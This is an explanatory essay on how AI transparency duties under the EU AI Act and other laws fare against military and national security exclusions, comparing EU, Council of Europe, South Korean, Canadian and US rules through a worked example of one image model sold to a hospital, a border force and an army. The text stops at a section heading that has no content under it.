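# Can legal transparency requirements for AI survive in defense and national security?

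## What AI transparency rules ask for, and what official secrecy protects

Much of AI regulation consists of transparency duties, which are legal obligations to disclose, document, register or explain an AI system to a specified audience. A company that sells an AI system may have to keep a technical file on it, tell customers how accurate it is, enter it in a register or report an accident. A public authority that uses the system may have to tell people what part it played in decisions about them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies buy much of the same technology, sometimes from the same companies, but they work under secrecy laws, and an official can go to prison for showing a test report to someone not authorized to see it.

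The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains the fullest set of transparency duties. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as the world's first comprehensive AI law. The Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, and a system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including policing and border control. Annex I covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, when AI is a safety component of the product or is itself the product. Most AI falls under neither annex. When the Commission proposed the Act, the estimate was that 85% of systems would carry no obligations.

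Suppose a company trains a model that recognizes objects in images and sells nearly the same software to three buyers. A hospital equipment supplier builds it into a scanner that marks possible tumors for a radiologist. A border police force runs it on camera footage to detect people crossing a frontier. An army runs it on drone video to pick out vehicles, and its analysts use the results when they choose targets. The EU AI Act covers the scanner through Annex I and the border police system through Annex III, but it excludes the army's version because that system is used exclusively for military purposes.

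### Eight kinds of duty

Article 11 of the Act requires a developer to write technical documentation before it sells a system. This file must show that the system meets the legal requirements and give authorities and certifiers what they need to check this, but it does not go to the public. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, lets smaller firms use a shorter form.

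Event logs are records that a system produces while it runs. Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. How much a log reveals depends on what the designers chose to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that current logs mostly capture inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion over what people and the system were each supposed to do. At the border, such a log would show that the model flagged a figure at 02:14, but not whether the officer on duty looked at the picture before sending a patrol.

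*Article 13* requires the developer to give the buyer instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could lower it and, where applicable, the information a user needs to interpret an output. *Article 27* requires an impact assessment from some of the organizations that use these systems, namely public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers. Before first use, they must write down whom the system will affect, what harm it could do them, how people will supervise it and what happens if it goes wrong. They must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

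*Article 49* requires developers to register Annex III systems in an EU database before sale, and public authorities to register their use of them. *Article 73* gives the developer at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the regulator, ten if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

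The Act also provides for outside audits, in which someone other than the people who build or run a system examines it. Before sale, an independent certifier may have to assess the system. Among Annex III uses, the text in the Official Journal of the European Union limits this to biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, and developers of other Annex III systems assess their own. After sale, regulators can demand the documentation and training data, and also the source code if the other evidence does not settle whether the system complies. The EU's AI Office does this for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it may enter business premises, copy records and appoint independent auditors.

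Hardly any of these requirements are binding yet. The 2026 amendments postponed Articles 11, 12, 13 and 27 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and, so far as they apply, to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first harmonized standard came out only in October 2026. The amendments did not postpone the parts of the Act containing the articles on certification, registration, incidents and explanations (43, 49, 73 and 86), so their formal date remains 2 August 2026. But the amendments did postpone the article that determines which systems count as high-risk, and on a plain reading the other four have little to apply to until it takes effect. The Commission's *Timeline for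 the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is consistent with that reading, since it gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the Annex III rules as a whole.

The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already in use unless their design changes significantly. Developers and users of systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A border force that installs its cameras in 2027 could therefore run them for about three years before these duties apply.

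The table shows what each article would require for two of the three buyers once the rules take effect. Its entries apply if the scanner needs outside certification under medical device law and the border cameras detect people without identifying them.

| Duty | Main recipient | Hospital scanner (from August 2028) | Border cameras (from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Regulators, certifiers | Yes | Yes |
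| Event logs (Art. 12) | Developer and user, regulators on request | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions for use (Art. 13) | Buyer | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit before sale (Art. 43) | Certifier | Yes | No, the developer assesses itself |
| Impact assessment (Art. 27) | Regulator | No | Yes |
| Registration (Art. 49) | Public or authorities | No | Yes, in a non-public section |
| Incident reports (Art. 73) | Regulator | Only for breaches of fundamental rights | Yes |
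| Explanation (Art. 86) | Affected person | No | Yes, unless other law restricts it |

The hospital column has more gaps than one might expect for the most ordinary civilian buyer. The gaps are smaller in practice than they look, because medical device law has its own accident reports and data protection law may give patients some right to information. The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where product law already protects people well enough for some of the Act's duties to be reduced further. A column for the army would be empty. The main legal check on its purchase is the state's own weapons review, and the state has no duty to show anyone the result.

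### Five audiences

Calling an AI system transparent is incomplete without stating to whom. Five audiences matter when a police force, an army or an intelligence agency uses the system.

Anything a state publishes for voters, journalists and researchers is also available to smugglers and foreign intelligence officers. This is why duties to disclose information to the public are usually the first to be dropped.

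The affected person is the individual subject to a decision, such as the patient in the hospital or the traveler whom a patrol stops at the border. For the army, it may be the driver of a vehicle that the model picked out. The driver could be dead by the time anyone asks about the decision, or living in territory where informing the driver would also inform the enemy.

A cleared overseer is an auditor, legislator, board member or judge who is allowed to see classified material and is independent of the agency using the AI. Such overseers can learn a lot without the public learning anything, but everyone else has to trust their findings without being able to check them.

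An ally is a state that fights alongside the state using the system or shares intelligence with it. If the army passes on a list of vehicles that the model found, the ally's commanders need some idea of how often such lists are wrong. Their own law may also forbid things that the army's law permits. Allies usually get more information than the public but less than a cleared overseer.

A rival state is a difficult case because it may have a legitimate interest in knowing that the army keeps a promise, for instance that a human approves every strike. But it also has a strong interest in learning how to fool the model.

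A duty can fail for one of these audiences and hold for another, as registration under Article 49 does. Anyone can read an ordinary public authority's entry, which includes a summary of its impact assessment. Border police entries go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. These entries are also shorter. The developer's part omits the description of the system's data and operating logic, and the police force's part contains little more than contact details and a link. Travelers keep a right to an explanation under Article 86, unless EU or national law restricts it, but without access to the register it is hard for them to know that there is a system to ask about.

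### Explaining an output and disclosing a model

Explainability is the degree to which people can learn, in terms they can use, why an AI system gave a particular output. Officials who resist transparency and campaigners who demand it both tend to confuse explainability with handing over the model.

An image-recognition model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model labels most pictures correctly. Disclosing the model means giving someone those weights, perhaps with the code and the training images. A traveler could not learn from them why a patrol turned up. Even an engineer who tested the model might find no short explanation of why it labeled a particular frame as it did.

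An explanation is narrower and can take several forms. It can be a heat map of the parts of the frame that most influenced the label, a counterfactual that states what would have had to be different for the model not to raise an alert, or an account of the procedure, for example that the system flagged a figure by the fence, an officer watched the footage, and the officer sent a patrol. Article 86 mostly concerns the last form, since it covers the system's role in the decision and does not oblige the police to reveal the model's inner workings. Article 13 is looser still, because it requires the developer to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", which leaves room for systems that have no such ability.

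Technical explanations can mislead. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some popular heat-map methods produce nearly the same picture after a researcher scrambles the model's weights, so a convincing image can have little to do with how the model works. An account of the procedure avoids this problem because officials can check it against records and witnesses.

A state can therefore keep a model secret and still give reasons for what it did with the output. But those reasons can reveal some of what the model detects. If the border force told every person it stopped which detail had triggered the alert, smugglers could compare these explanations and learn what to hide.

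### Classification and the reasons for it

An authorized official classifies information by formally deciding that its release would harm the state. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set three levels by expected harm: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Access requires a clearance, which the government grants after a background check.

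To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance and, under the need-to-know rule, must also require that particular information for an official task. Whoever holds the information decides whether the person requires it, so an auditor with the highest clearance can still be refused. When allies share secrets, the state that supplied the information often decides who else may see it, so an army may be unable to show its own parliament something that came from a partner.

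States give three main reasons for secrecy that bear on AI, and each conflicts with a specific transparency duty. The oldest is to protect sources and methods, the people and techniques that produce intelligence. Suppose the army retrained its model on satellite pictures and on photographs that an informant took inside a foreign depot. A description of the training data, which Article 13 requires of civilian developers when appropriate, could reveal how sharp the satellite's images are and that someone had been inside the depot.

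Disclosure could also help an enemy develop countermeasures. An enemy who learns that the model relies heavily on a truck's outline can change the outline with netting, or park decoys. An enemy who has the weights can do better by testing disguises on a copy of the model until one works. This is a strong argument against publishing the weights, but a weaker one against publishing, for example, the rule that an analyst must confirm every detection.

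Civilian transparency law covers test results because they tell buyers when to distrust a system, so Article 13 requires disclosure of the "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect accuracy. If the army's model misses half of all vehicles in fog, that is the most useful fact in the file for its own commanders, and it is just as useful to an enemy planning to move in fog.

None of these reasons for secrecy applies to everything about a system. An enemy seems unlikely to profit from knowing that a test took place, who signed the approval, or which office investigates mistakes. Security officials reply with what is often called the mosaic argument, that an adversary who collects enough harmless facts may work out the secret. This is sometimes right, but the argument has no natural limit, because almost any fact could help reveal a secret when combined with others.

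Secrecy can hide a system's failures as well as its capabilities. Executive Order 13526 forbade officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. But the official who decides how to mark a report on a failed system often works for the agency it would embarrass, and readers without a clearance cannot tell whether the official had a legitimate reason for the marking.

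## How civilian AI laws exclude military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes military, defense and national security uses entirely, so the army in the example has no duties under the Act. The border police get only partial exemptions, which keep a use inside the law but remove or hide some of its duties. This difference matters most when something goes wrong. A regulator can still demand the file on the border system, which the public cannot see, but has no power under the Act to ask the army for anything.

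### Article 2(3), clause by clause

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, begins by excluding areas outside the scope of EU law. It also states that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. A private contractor that runs a database for an intelligence service therefore gets the same protection as the service itself.

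The Act's main exclusion applies "where and in so far" someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system exclusively for a military, defense or national security purpose, whether or not anyone has modified the system.

The words "where and in so far" make the exclusion apply to an activity rather than a product. Whether the Act covers a particular model therefore depends on who is selling or using it, and for what purpose. The same software can be excluded when an army uses it and covered when the police use it, even at the same time.

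Because the exclusion covers systems used "with or without modification", an army can buy a civilian product, use it unchanged, and still stay outside the Act.

The word "exclusively" mostly matters to the seller. A company that offers the same product to armies and police forces is selling for mixed purposes, so it has the same obligations as the developer of a police system. An army that buys the product has no obligations under the law, because its own use is purely military.

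The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it depends on the purpose of the activity rather than who carries it out. A private firm that analyzes drone video under contract to the army is outside the Act, but the Act applies to soldiers who use a system to police a demonstration.

The Act defines none of the three excluded purposes, so it is unclear whether they cover uses such as a defense ministry's software for sorting applications for office jobs. Most employers will owe duties for such a tool because recruitment is on the Annex III list. A court might decide that hiring a missile engineer is a "defence purpose" but hiring a canteen manager is not.

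The Act normally covers a foreign company whose system runs abroad if someone uses the output in the EU, because otherwise companies could avoid the law by moving their servers. The last part of Article 2(3) makes an exception for output used in the EU exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If the image company ran its model in the United States and sent a European army only a list of vehicle positions, neither would have obligations under the Act. If the army then passed the list to the border police to help them stop smugglers, the use would no longer be exclusively military, and the Act could apply to the company, which might never learn what the army had done with the list.

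The exclusion also applies to the Act's outright bans, such as the ban on building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet. Exemption from these bans is the exclusion's main practical effect for now, because the bans have applied since February 2025 and the high-risk duties have not started. An intelligence service that built such a database purely for national security would not breach the Act, though it might well breach other laws.

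### The reasons in Recital 24

Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles but are not binding by themselves. In Recital 24, the legislators justified the exclusion on two grounds.

One reason the EU AI Act excludes national security uses is competence, meaning which level of government has the power to act. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, and the EU may legislate only where the treaties allow it. The legislators also cited the specific operational needs and national rules of national security work.

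The other ground, which applies to military uses, is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI connected with lethal force and other military activities (Recital 24). The relevant part is international humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflict is fought.

The claim about international law is a weak defense of secrecy. International humanitarian law limits what armies may do to people, but it has no equivalent of a public register or a right to an explanation, and the weapons review that some states must carry out is done by the state itself. Constantino and van der Linden, who review the relevant treaties in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (2025), add that enforcement, if it comes at all, comes years later and does nothing for the victims. The claim also doesn't justify the whole exclusion, because armies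 use AI for tasks such as scheduling repairs and translating documents, which humanitarian law barely covers, though few such uses would be high-risk under the Act anyway.

Constantino and van der Linden give the Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017 as an example of national rules. It lets the country's intelligence service use algorithmic tools but requires accurate and complete data and trustworthy models. They suggest that these requirements may match Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act, on human oversight and on accuracy and robustness, in which case regulating the service twice would achieve little. But those articles concern how well a system works and who supervises it. A Dutch citizen who wanted to know what systems the service runs would need something more like Article 49. They also ask what happens in states whose intelligence services have a questionable record, and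 there is no good answer to that question if regulation is left to national rules.

In reply to the competence argument, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, which seven other campaign groups endorsed during the negotiations, argues that the Act sets minimum standards for products and does not regulate security policy. These basic standards require a system to be accurate, robust and secure, and to work as specified. On this view, excluding security agencies means that they may end up with unreliable software where mistakes do the most harm.

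That is a fair point about quality, but it overlooks what the documents would contain. A regulator that held the technical files of several European armies would know in what weather each army's image model fails, and foreign intelligence services would try hard to get those files. The Act could have addressed this risk with strict confidentiality rules and security-cleared inspectors, as it does for the police, so the risk is a better argument for a special regime than for a total exclusion.

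Defenders of the exclusions also say that military AI is still regulated. Raluca Besliu's *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (2026) quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who says that procurement, certification and operational standards for defense systems are "de facto mandatory". He is very likely right, since armies need software that works. But suppliers meet these standards to satisfy the army, and nobody else is entitled to see the results.

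### Systems that cross between civilian and military use

Recital 24 also contains most of the Act's text on systems that move between excluded and covered uses. The table shows how it applies to the three-buyer example and two later events.

| What happens | Does the Act cover the sale? | Does the Act cover the use? |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells an army-only edition | No | No |
| The company sells one edition to the army and the border police | Yes | Border police yes, army no |
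| The army buys the border police edition and retrains it on satellite pictures | Yes, as a sale for police use | No |
| The army lends its own edition to a rescue service during a flood | No | Yes, for as long as the loan lasts |
| The company sells the army-only edition to a police force | Yes | Yes |

Selling the same edition to the army and the border police has a side effect that probably no one intended. Because the police also buy it, the company must write a technical file, which a civilian regulator can inspect. If the army had ordered its own product, it would get only the documents its contract required. Buying the shared edition therefore gives the army better documentation and leaves civilian authorities with more evidence about the product.

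Companies will decide on commercial grounds whether to sell one version or two. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that suppliers with both kinds of customer will have to develop at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. That seems too strong, because Recital 24 allows a company to sell one compliant system to everybody. She also doubts that building separate security products just to avoid the Act would be profitable. It might still be profitable for a defense company that sells mainly to armies and only occasionally to a police force.

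Selling a military system to the police is harder than the reverse. Under Recital 24, the EU AI Act applies as soon as anyone uses a military system for other purposes, "temporarily or permanently", and whoever uses it for the new purpose should make it comply. If the company sells the system to the police, it becomes the developer of a police system and must produce all the required documentation. If the army hands the software over, that job falls to the police.

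Either way, somebody has to describe training data they may not be allowed to describe. The army's model learned partly from an informant's photographs of a foreign depot. A company that removed those photographs and retrained the model could document the result, but it would be selling a different model. A police force that received the finished software might not know the photographs existed.

The 2026 amendments help a little. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the original developer of a system to hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access when someone turns that system into a high-risk one. A developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The duty also probably does not bind a company that has sold the system only to an army, because the Act does not cover that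 sale.

Aljosa Ajanovic, of the digital rights group EDRi, told Besliu that checking a system only when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or what they assumed. This is a good objection to relying on Recital 24 alone. The recital creates an obligation when a system moves into civilian use but makes no one responsible for detecting the move.

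It is hard to establish how often AI systems move from military to civilian use. Besliu found no EU institution that tracks AI funded by the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, after a project ends. She names two projects, worth €18 million and €13.5 million, whose participants include the German company Hensoldt and the Spanish company Indra. Indra markets an AI product for both defense and civil infrastructure. Hensoldt has built mission computers that can connect military sensors to civilian aircraft electronics, though it says no customer has used the computers or the sensors for civilian purposes. These examples are evidence that companies could move technology from military to civilian use, but not that any has broken the rules.

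Some uses covered by the Act also carry few duties. The rescue service that borrows the army's model to find people on rooftops comes under the Act for a few days, but locating flood victims is not obviously on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. If it is not, the service would have very few duties.

### How governments negotiated the exclusion

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained a shorter exclusion, for AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". It did not mention national security. Member states added the national security exclusion later that year, when Slovenia held the rotating presidency of the Council, where they negotiate EU laws. This history weakens the claim that the treaties required that exclusion, since the Commission, whose lawyers check proposals against the treaties, had proposed a law without it.

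The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked for the opposite change. It wanted to limit the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy, and to keep EU law in force for any national security exemption. Among other gaps, it said the draft left unclear whether the Act would cover a company that built a product for armies on its own initiative. The final text excludes any system that a company places on the market exclusively for military purposes. The group also asked whether soldiers who use facial recognition on a peacekeeping mission are pursuing a military purpose. That remains unclear, because Recital 24 puts "humanitarian purposes" inside the Act, and peacekeeping can be both military and humanitarian.

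The Council adopted its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. They reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023 and formally adopted the law in the spring of 2024. According to Vogiatzoglou's Verfassungsblog article, Article 2(3) took its final form in the last stage of these talks. She traces its wording to the governments' 2021 version of the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on the confidentiality of communications. In both texts the exclusion covers private companies as well as state bodies.

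The governments agreed on the wording of the ePrivacy Regulation, which never became law, a few months after losing two cases on this point at the EU's highest court. Vogiatzoglou reads the exclusion as their response to the judges. The timing and the similar wording support her reading, though neither proves what the negotiators intended.

### The Court of Justice on national security

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net* on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned UK ministers' orders that telecommunications companies give intelligence agencies bulk records of people's communications. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that required companies to store such records. Several governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because national security was their own responsibility.

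The Court disagreed. It accepted that states define their own security interests, but held that a national security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". EU law already regulated how telecommunications companies handled their customers' data, and a government order did not change that. But if a state's own agents intercepted communications without imposing obligations on the companies, EU communications law would not apply, and people would have to rely mainly on national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights.

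Vogiatzoglou uses this distinction to challenge Article 2(3). The Court held that EU law applies when private companies such as telephone companies are involved, but the exclusion applies to any type of entity, including a private company that sells surveillance software to an intelligence service. She argues in Verfassungsblog that the Court's case law ranks with the treaties, above an ordinary regulation, so the exclusion arguably has to give way.

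A counterargument is that the judges in 2020 were interpreting a law that the EU had already passed and that covered the companies. They held that a government may not step outside a law that applies to it, not that the EU must legislate on every subject within its reach. In the AI Act, the legislators explicitly set the boundary themselves. Even critics such as Constantino and van der Linden conclude from the judgment only that the treaties do not *require* an exclusion for national security, and a law can contain provisions that the treaties do not require.

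The defenders of Article 2(3) probably have the better argument about whether it is valid as a whole. The judgments are likely to matter more in deciding how far the exclusion reaches and which other laws still apply.

EU law limits what a government can call national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court defined it as the protection of the state's essential functions, including against activities "capable of seriously destabilising" a country's basic structures, such as terrorism. Ordinary crime and general tension, even when serious, fall under public security, and the AI Act still covers police work on them. According to Verfassungsblog, a threat to national security must be severe and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent.

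This is hard to apply to a product. A company that sells cameras to the border force cannot know whether a terrorist threat will be foreseeable three years later. The agencies also overlap. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law observes that developers will not build one system for drug cases and another for bomb threats. It cites Pegasus, the phone-hacking software made by the Israeli company NSO Group, which was nominally for national security but which states allegedly also used, and abused, in law enforcement.

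The border example shows how a government might exploit this. Its cameras detect people crossing a frontier, which is border control and therefore covered by the Act. An interior minister could announce that terrorists use the same route and that the cameras now serve national security. If the cameras were also still used to catch smugglers, their use would not be exclusively for national security and the claim should fail. But the Act does not require an agency to tell anyone that it is relying on the exclusion, so a regulator might never get the chance to reject the claim.

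The other EU laws that apply offer more solid protection. Data protection law has its own exclusion for national security, but the 2020 judgments limit it. If an intelligence service trains or runs a model on data from a private company, data protection rules and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights can still apply, regardless of Article 2(3).

One of the French measures in *La Quadrature du Net* was an early version of security AI, software that scanned communications records for patterns suggesting terrorism. The Court allowed this only when the state faced a serious, genuine threat that was present or foreseeable, and subject to review by a court or an independent body. The criteria had to be specific and reliable, and a person had to check each match before the authorities acted against anyone. The state also had to publish general information about the analysis and notify people it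 singled out for closer examination, once telling them would no longer endanger its work. These conditions overlap with the AI Act's rules on human oversight and transparency, and they bind agencies that the Act does not cover. They do not help in the army's case, where the video comes from its own drones.

### Partial exemptions for police, migration and border authorities

The Act still covers police forces, but they have fewer duties and fewer people can see what they register. Article 49(4) puts their high-risk systems, and those of migration and asylum authorities, in the same non-public section of the EU register as the border cameras. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, the national regulators with access to that section are those named in Article 74(8), which are data protection authorities or bodies that must meet the same standards of independence. That makes them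 more credible recipients of the information than a ministry would be.

The register gives officials with access little information. It lists each system's name, its purpose and whether it is still in use, but omits the certificate, the instructions for use and the summary of the impact assessment. When a developer has judged that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, an ordinary entry names the legal condition on which the developer relies. The police version omits this, so officials must ask for the developer's assessment to find out why the system was not treated as high-risk. The European Union's 2026 amendments also deleted the list of countries from these entries without correcting Article 49(4), which now refers to a field that no longer exists.

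Article 78 governs what regulators may do with the information they collect. Its text, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, national security interests and classified information, and lets regulators request only what they strictly need. National regulators may exchange confidential information about police or border systems with each other and with the Commission. If disclosing that information would endanger security, nobody may disclose it without consulting the regulator that supplied it and the agency using the system. Because the rule requires only consultation, the police have no formal veto. Regulators may not exchange "sensitive operational data" at all, but the definition of that term is unclear, according to *Automating Authority*, an April 2025 report by the London civil liberties group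 Statewatch.

Under a further rule, police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop their own systems keep the technical documentation on their premises. The regulator can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it. If the army gave its model to a police force and the police adapted it, the police would keep the file. If the company sold the adapted version, the file would stay with the company.

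This arrangement comes closer than any other in the Act to what a transparency duty could look like inside an army. The document exists and an outside body can read it, but the secret information stays on the premises. Its effectiveness depends on whether the regulator has enough staff who both hold security clearances and understand machine learning. The state whose police are being inspected normally issues those clearances.

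Statewatch lists several more exemptions. In urgent cases, police and migration authorities may skip some checks before using a system. Police need not always tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. The Act does not apply to systems that foreign states operate if those states cooperate under an agreement with adequate safeguards, and authorities may use the results. The Act also protects only people located in the EU, so someone who applies for a visa from abroad gets no explanation under Article 86, even if an algorithm assessed the application. The report slightly overstates the exemptions when it lists the right to an explanation among the measures that do not apply to law enforcement, since Article 86 only lets other laws restrict that right.

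Police lobbying seems to have shaped these provisions. European police chiefs publicly asked for exemptions in May 2022. Statewatch also obtained a document crediting the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, with having "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act", including one on the mandatory publication of AI systems in use. Lobbyists tend to overstate their successes in internal papers, so the claim may be exaggerated. But the final text does keep those systems out of the public register, and Statewatch reports that the French government worked hard to weaken the safeguards.

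Defenders have a stronger case here than they do for the total exclusion, because a public list of every detection system at a border, with its purpose and location, would help smugglers plan. But this is a reason to withhold details about individual systems and places, not the number of systems a police force has or how many of them went through an impact assessment.

### Exclusions in other laws

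In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organization separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The treaty, called the Framework Convention, requires the states that join to adopt transparency and oversight measures for AI that could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3 treats defense and national security differently.

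The convention does not cover national defense, because the organization's founding statute of 1949 excludes defense from its work. For national security, a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention but may choose to. A state that does not apply it is still expected to act consistently with international law, including human rights law, and to respect its democratic institutions.

Constantino and van der Linden report that a December 2023 draft limited the exemption to "essential" national security interests, but the final text dropped that word. Even so, the final condition goes beyond anything in Article 2(3) of the AI Act, though how much it adds is debatable because states must obey human rights law anyway. Vogiatzoglou criticizes the exemption in Verfassungsblog, arguing that the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, so it is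 hard to see why an AI treaty built on it needs one.

South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since January 2026, is the closest parallel to the EU's approach outside Europe. Like the EU's exclusion, Article 4 depends on the AI's purpose, and it covers only AI for use solely in national defense or national security. But it leaves a presidential decree to specify which AI falls into that category. Outsiders can dispute a written definition, whereas in the EU each agency can decide in private what is excluded.

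Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025, would have exempted AI according to which institution controlled it. The act would not have applied to products, services or activities under the direction or control of the defense minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies, and the government could have added other departments by regulation. This test is much easier to apply than the EU's, because it is easier to find out who runs a program than whether it serves only military, defense or national security purposes. It is also cruder, since it would have exempted recruitment software under the defense minister's control even when used to fill civilian jobs. A police force, however, could not have gained an exemption by calling its cameras a national security measure unless the government had first named the force in a regulation.

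The United States has no general AI statute comparable to the EU's. It relies mostly on internal rules to govern AI in its national security systems, which are government information systems that are classified or serve military or intelligence functions.

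## Internal rules that take the place of excluded laws

American presidents regulate national security AI mainly through written orders to their own officials. Such an order binds them because the president is their superior. It needs no vote in Congress and can have secret parts. A later president can withdraw it in one sentence, and outsiders usually cannot sue when officials ignore it.

### The civilian baseline

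The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, sets the rules for the rest of the US government. In April 2025, OMB director Russell Vought sent all agencies its current memorandum on AI, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10.

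Under M-25-21, an agency must list its AI uses every year, send the list to OMB and post a public version on its website. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out the form. For each use, an agency may have to state what problem the AI is meant to solve, what it produces, who supplied it, what data went into it and whether it involves personal information. A use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights or safety. For deployed high-impact uses, the agency also reports whether it has tested the system, assessed its impact, arranged an independent review and set up an appeal process. Twenty common uses, such as transcribing meetings and sorting email, need only a collective entry.

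Agencies may withhold what the law protects from disclosure, but OMB tells them to remove only the protected details and publish the rest. They may not withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment. Executive Order 13526 sets a similar rule for classified information. If a US border agency bought the image company's cameras, a traveler might find the entry online with a few fields missing, though the agency could drop the whole entry if a legal exemption covered it. The EU puts all such entries in the non-public section of its register.

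M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is a component of a national security system, whichever agency runs it. For other AI, intelligence agencies file no inventory and need not follow the safeguards for high-impact AI, though Vought encourages them to. The Defense Department also files no inventory and does not have to certify that its staff use AI to schedule meetings, but it must follow the safeguards and publish a summary of each waiver it grants.

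M-25-21 presumes that hiring tools are high-impact, so if the Defense Department used software to sort applicants for canteen jobs, it would have to test the tool, assess its effects and, when appropriate, offer rejected applicants a human review. But the tool would not appear in any public inventory where applicants could learn of it.

Congress seems to have set part of this boundary itself. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to keep inventories, and Vought cites the Act when he exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from a related duty to publish AI strategies.

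For national security systems, he referred agencies to other policies, such as the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy and its directive on autonomy in weapons, and the intelligence agencies' ethical principles. He did not mention the most detailed rules then in force, which the White House had issued a little over five months earlier.

### The 2024 memorandum and its framework

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. Most of its rules on how agencies may use AI were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which covered AI in national security systems. The framework stated that either it or OMB's memorandum would govern all federal use of AI, apart from a few exceptions such as basic research.

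The framework prohibited nine kinds of AI use. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Some of the bans added little to existing law because they applied only to "unlawfully" disadvantaging people or suppressing speech.

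Three of the nine allowed the use under certain conditions. Agencies could infer a person's emotional state from data only for a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of government staff who had consented. An army could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and under trained supervision. An intelligence report based solely on AI output needed a warning that made this clear, which is a small transparency duty to the official or commander who reads it.

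Below the bans, the framework had a category of high-impact uses, defined much as in M-25-21 but with risks to national security and international norms added. It listed some uses as presumed high-impact, such as identifying people in real time from biometrics for military action, or labeling someone a suspected terrorist. Finding vehicles in drone video was not on the list. An American army that used the image model would have had to decide for itself whether the output was a principal basis for choosing targets, and it could have argued that the principal basis was the analysts' judgment.

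If the army had classified the model as high-impact, it would have had to do the following before using it:

- assess the purpose, the expected benefits, the possible failures and the quality of the data, and drop the model if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks
- test it in realistic conditions
- have someone outside the development team evaluate it, as far as practicable
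- train the operators and guard against too much reliance on the output

Monitoring and human reviews would continue while the model was in use. This covers much of what Articles 11, 13 and 27 of the EU AI Act require, but it all stays inside the government.

Each agency had a Chief AI Officer, whose duties included removing barriers to AI and promoting its benefits. Under the White House framework, the same officer could carry out the independent evaluation. The officer could also waive any of the safeguards for up to a year at a time, but had to consult civil liberties officers or other officials on waivers. This was a weakness because an official who wanted a project to succeed could both approve it and excuse it from the rules.

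### Who could learn what under the framework

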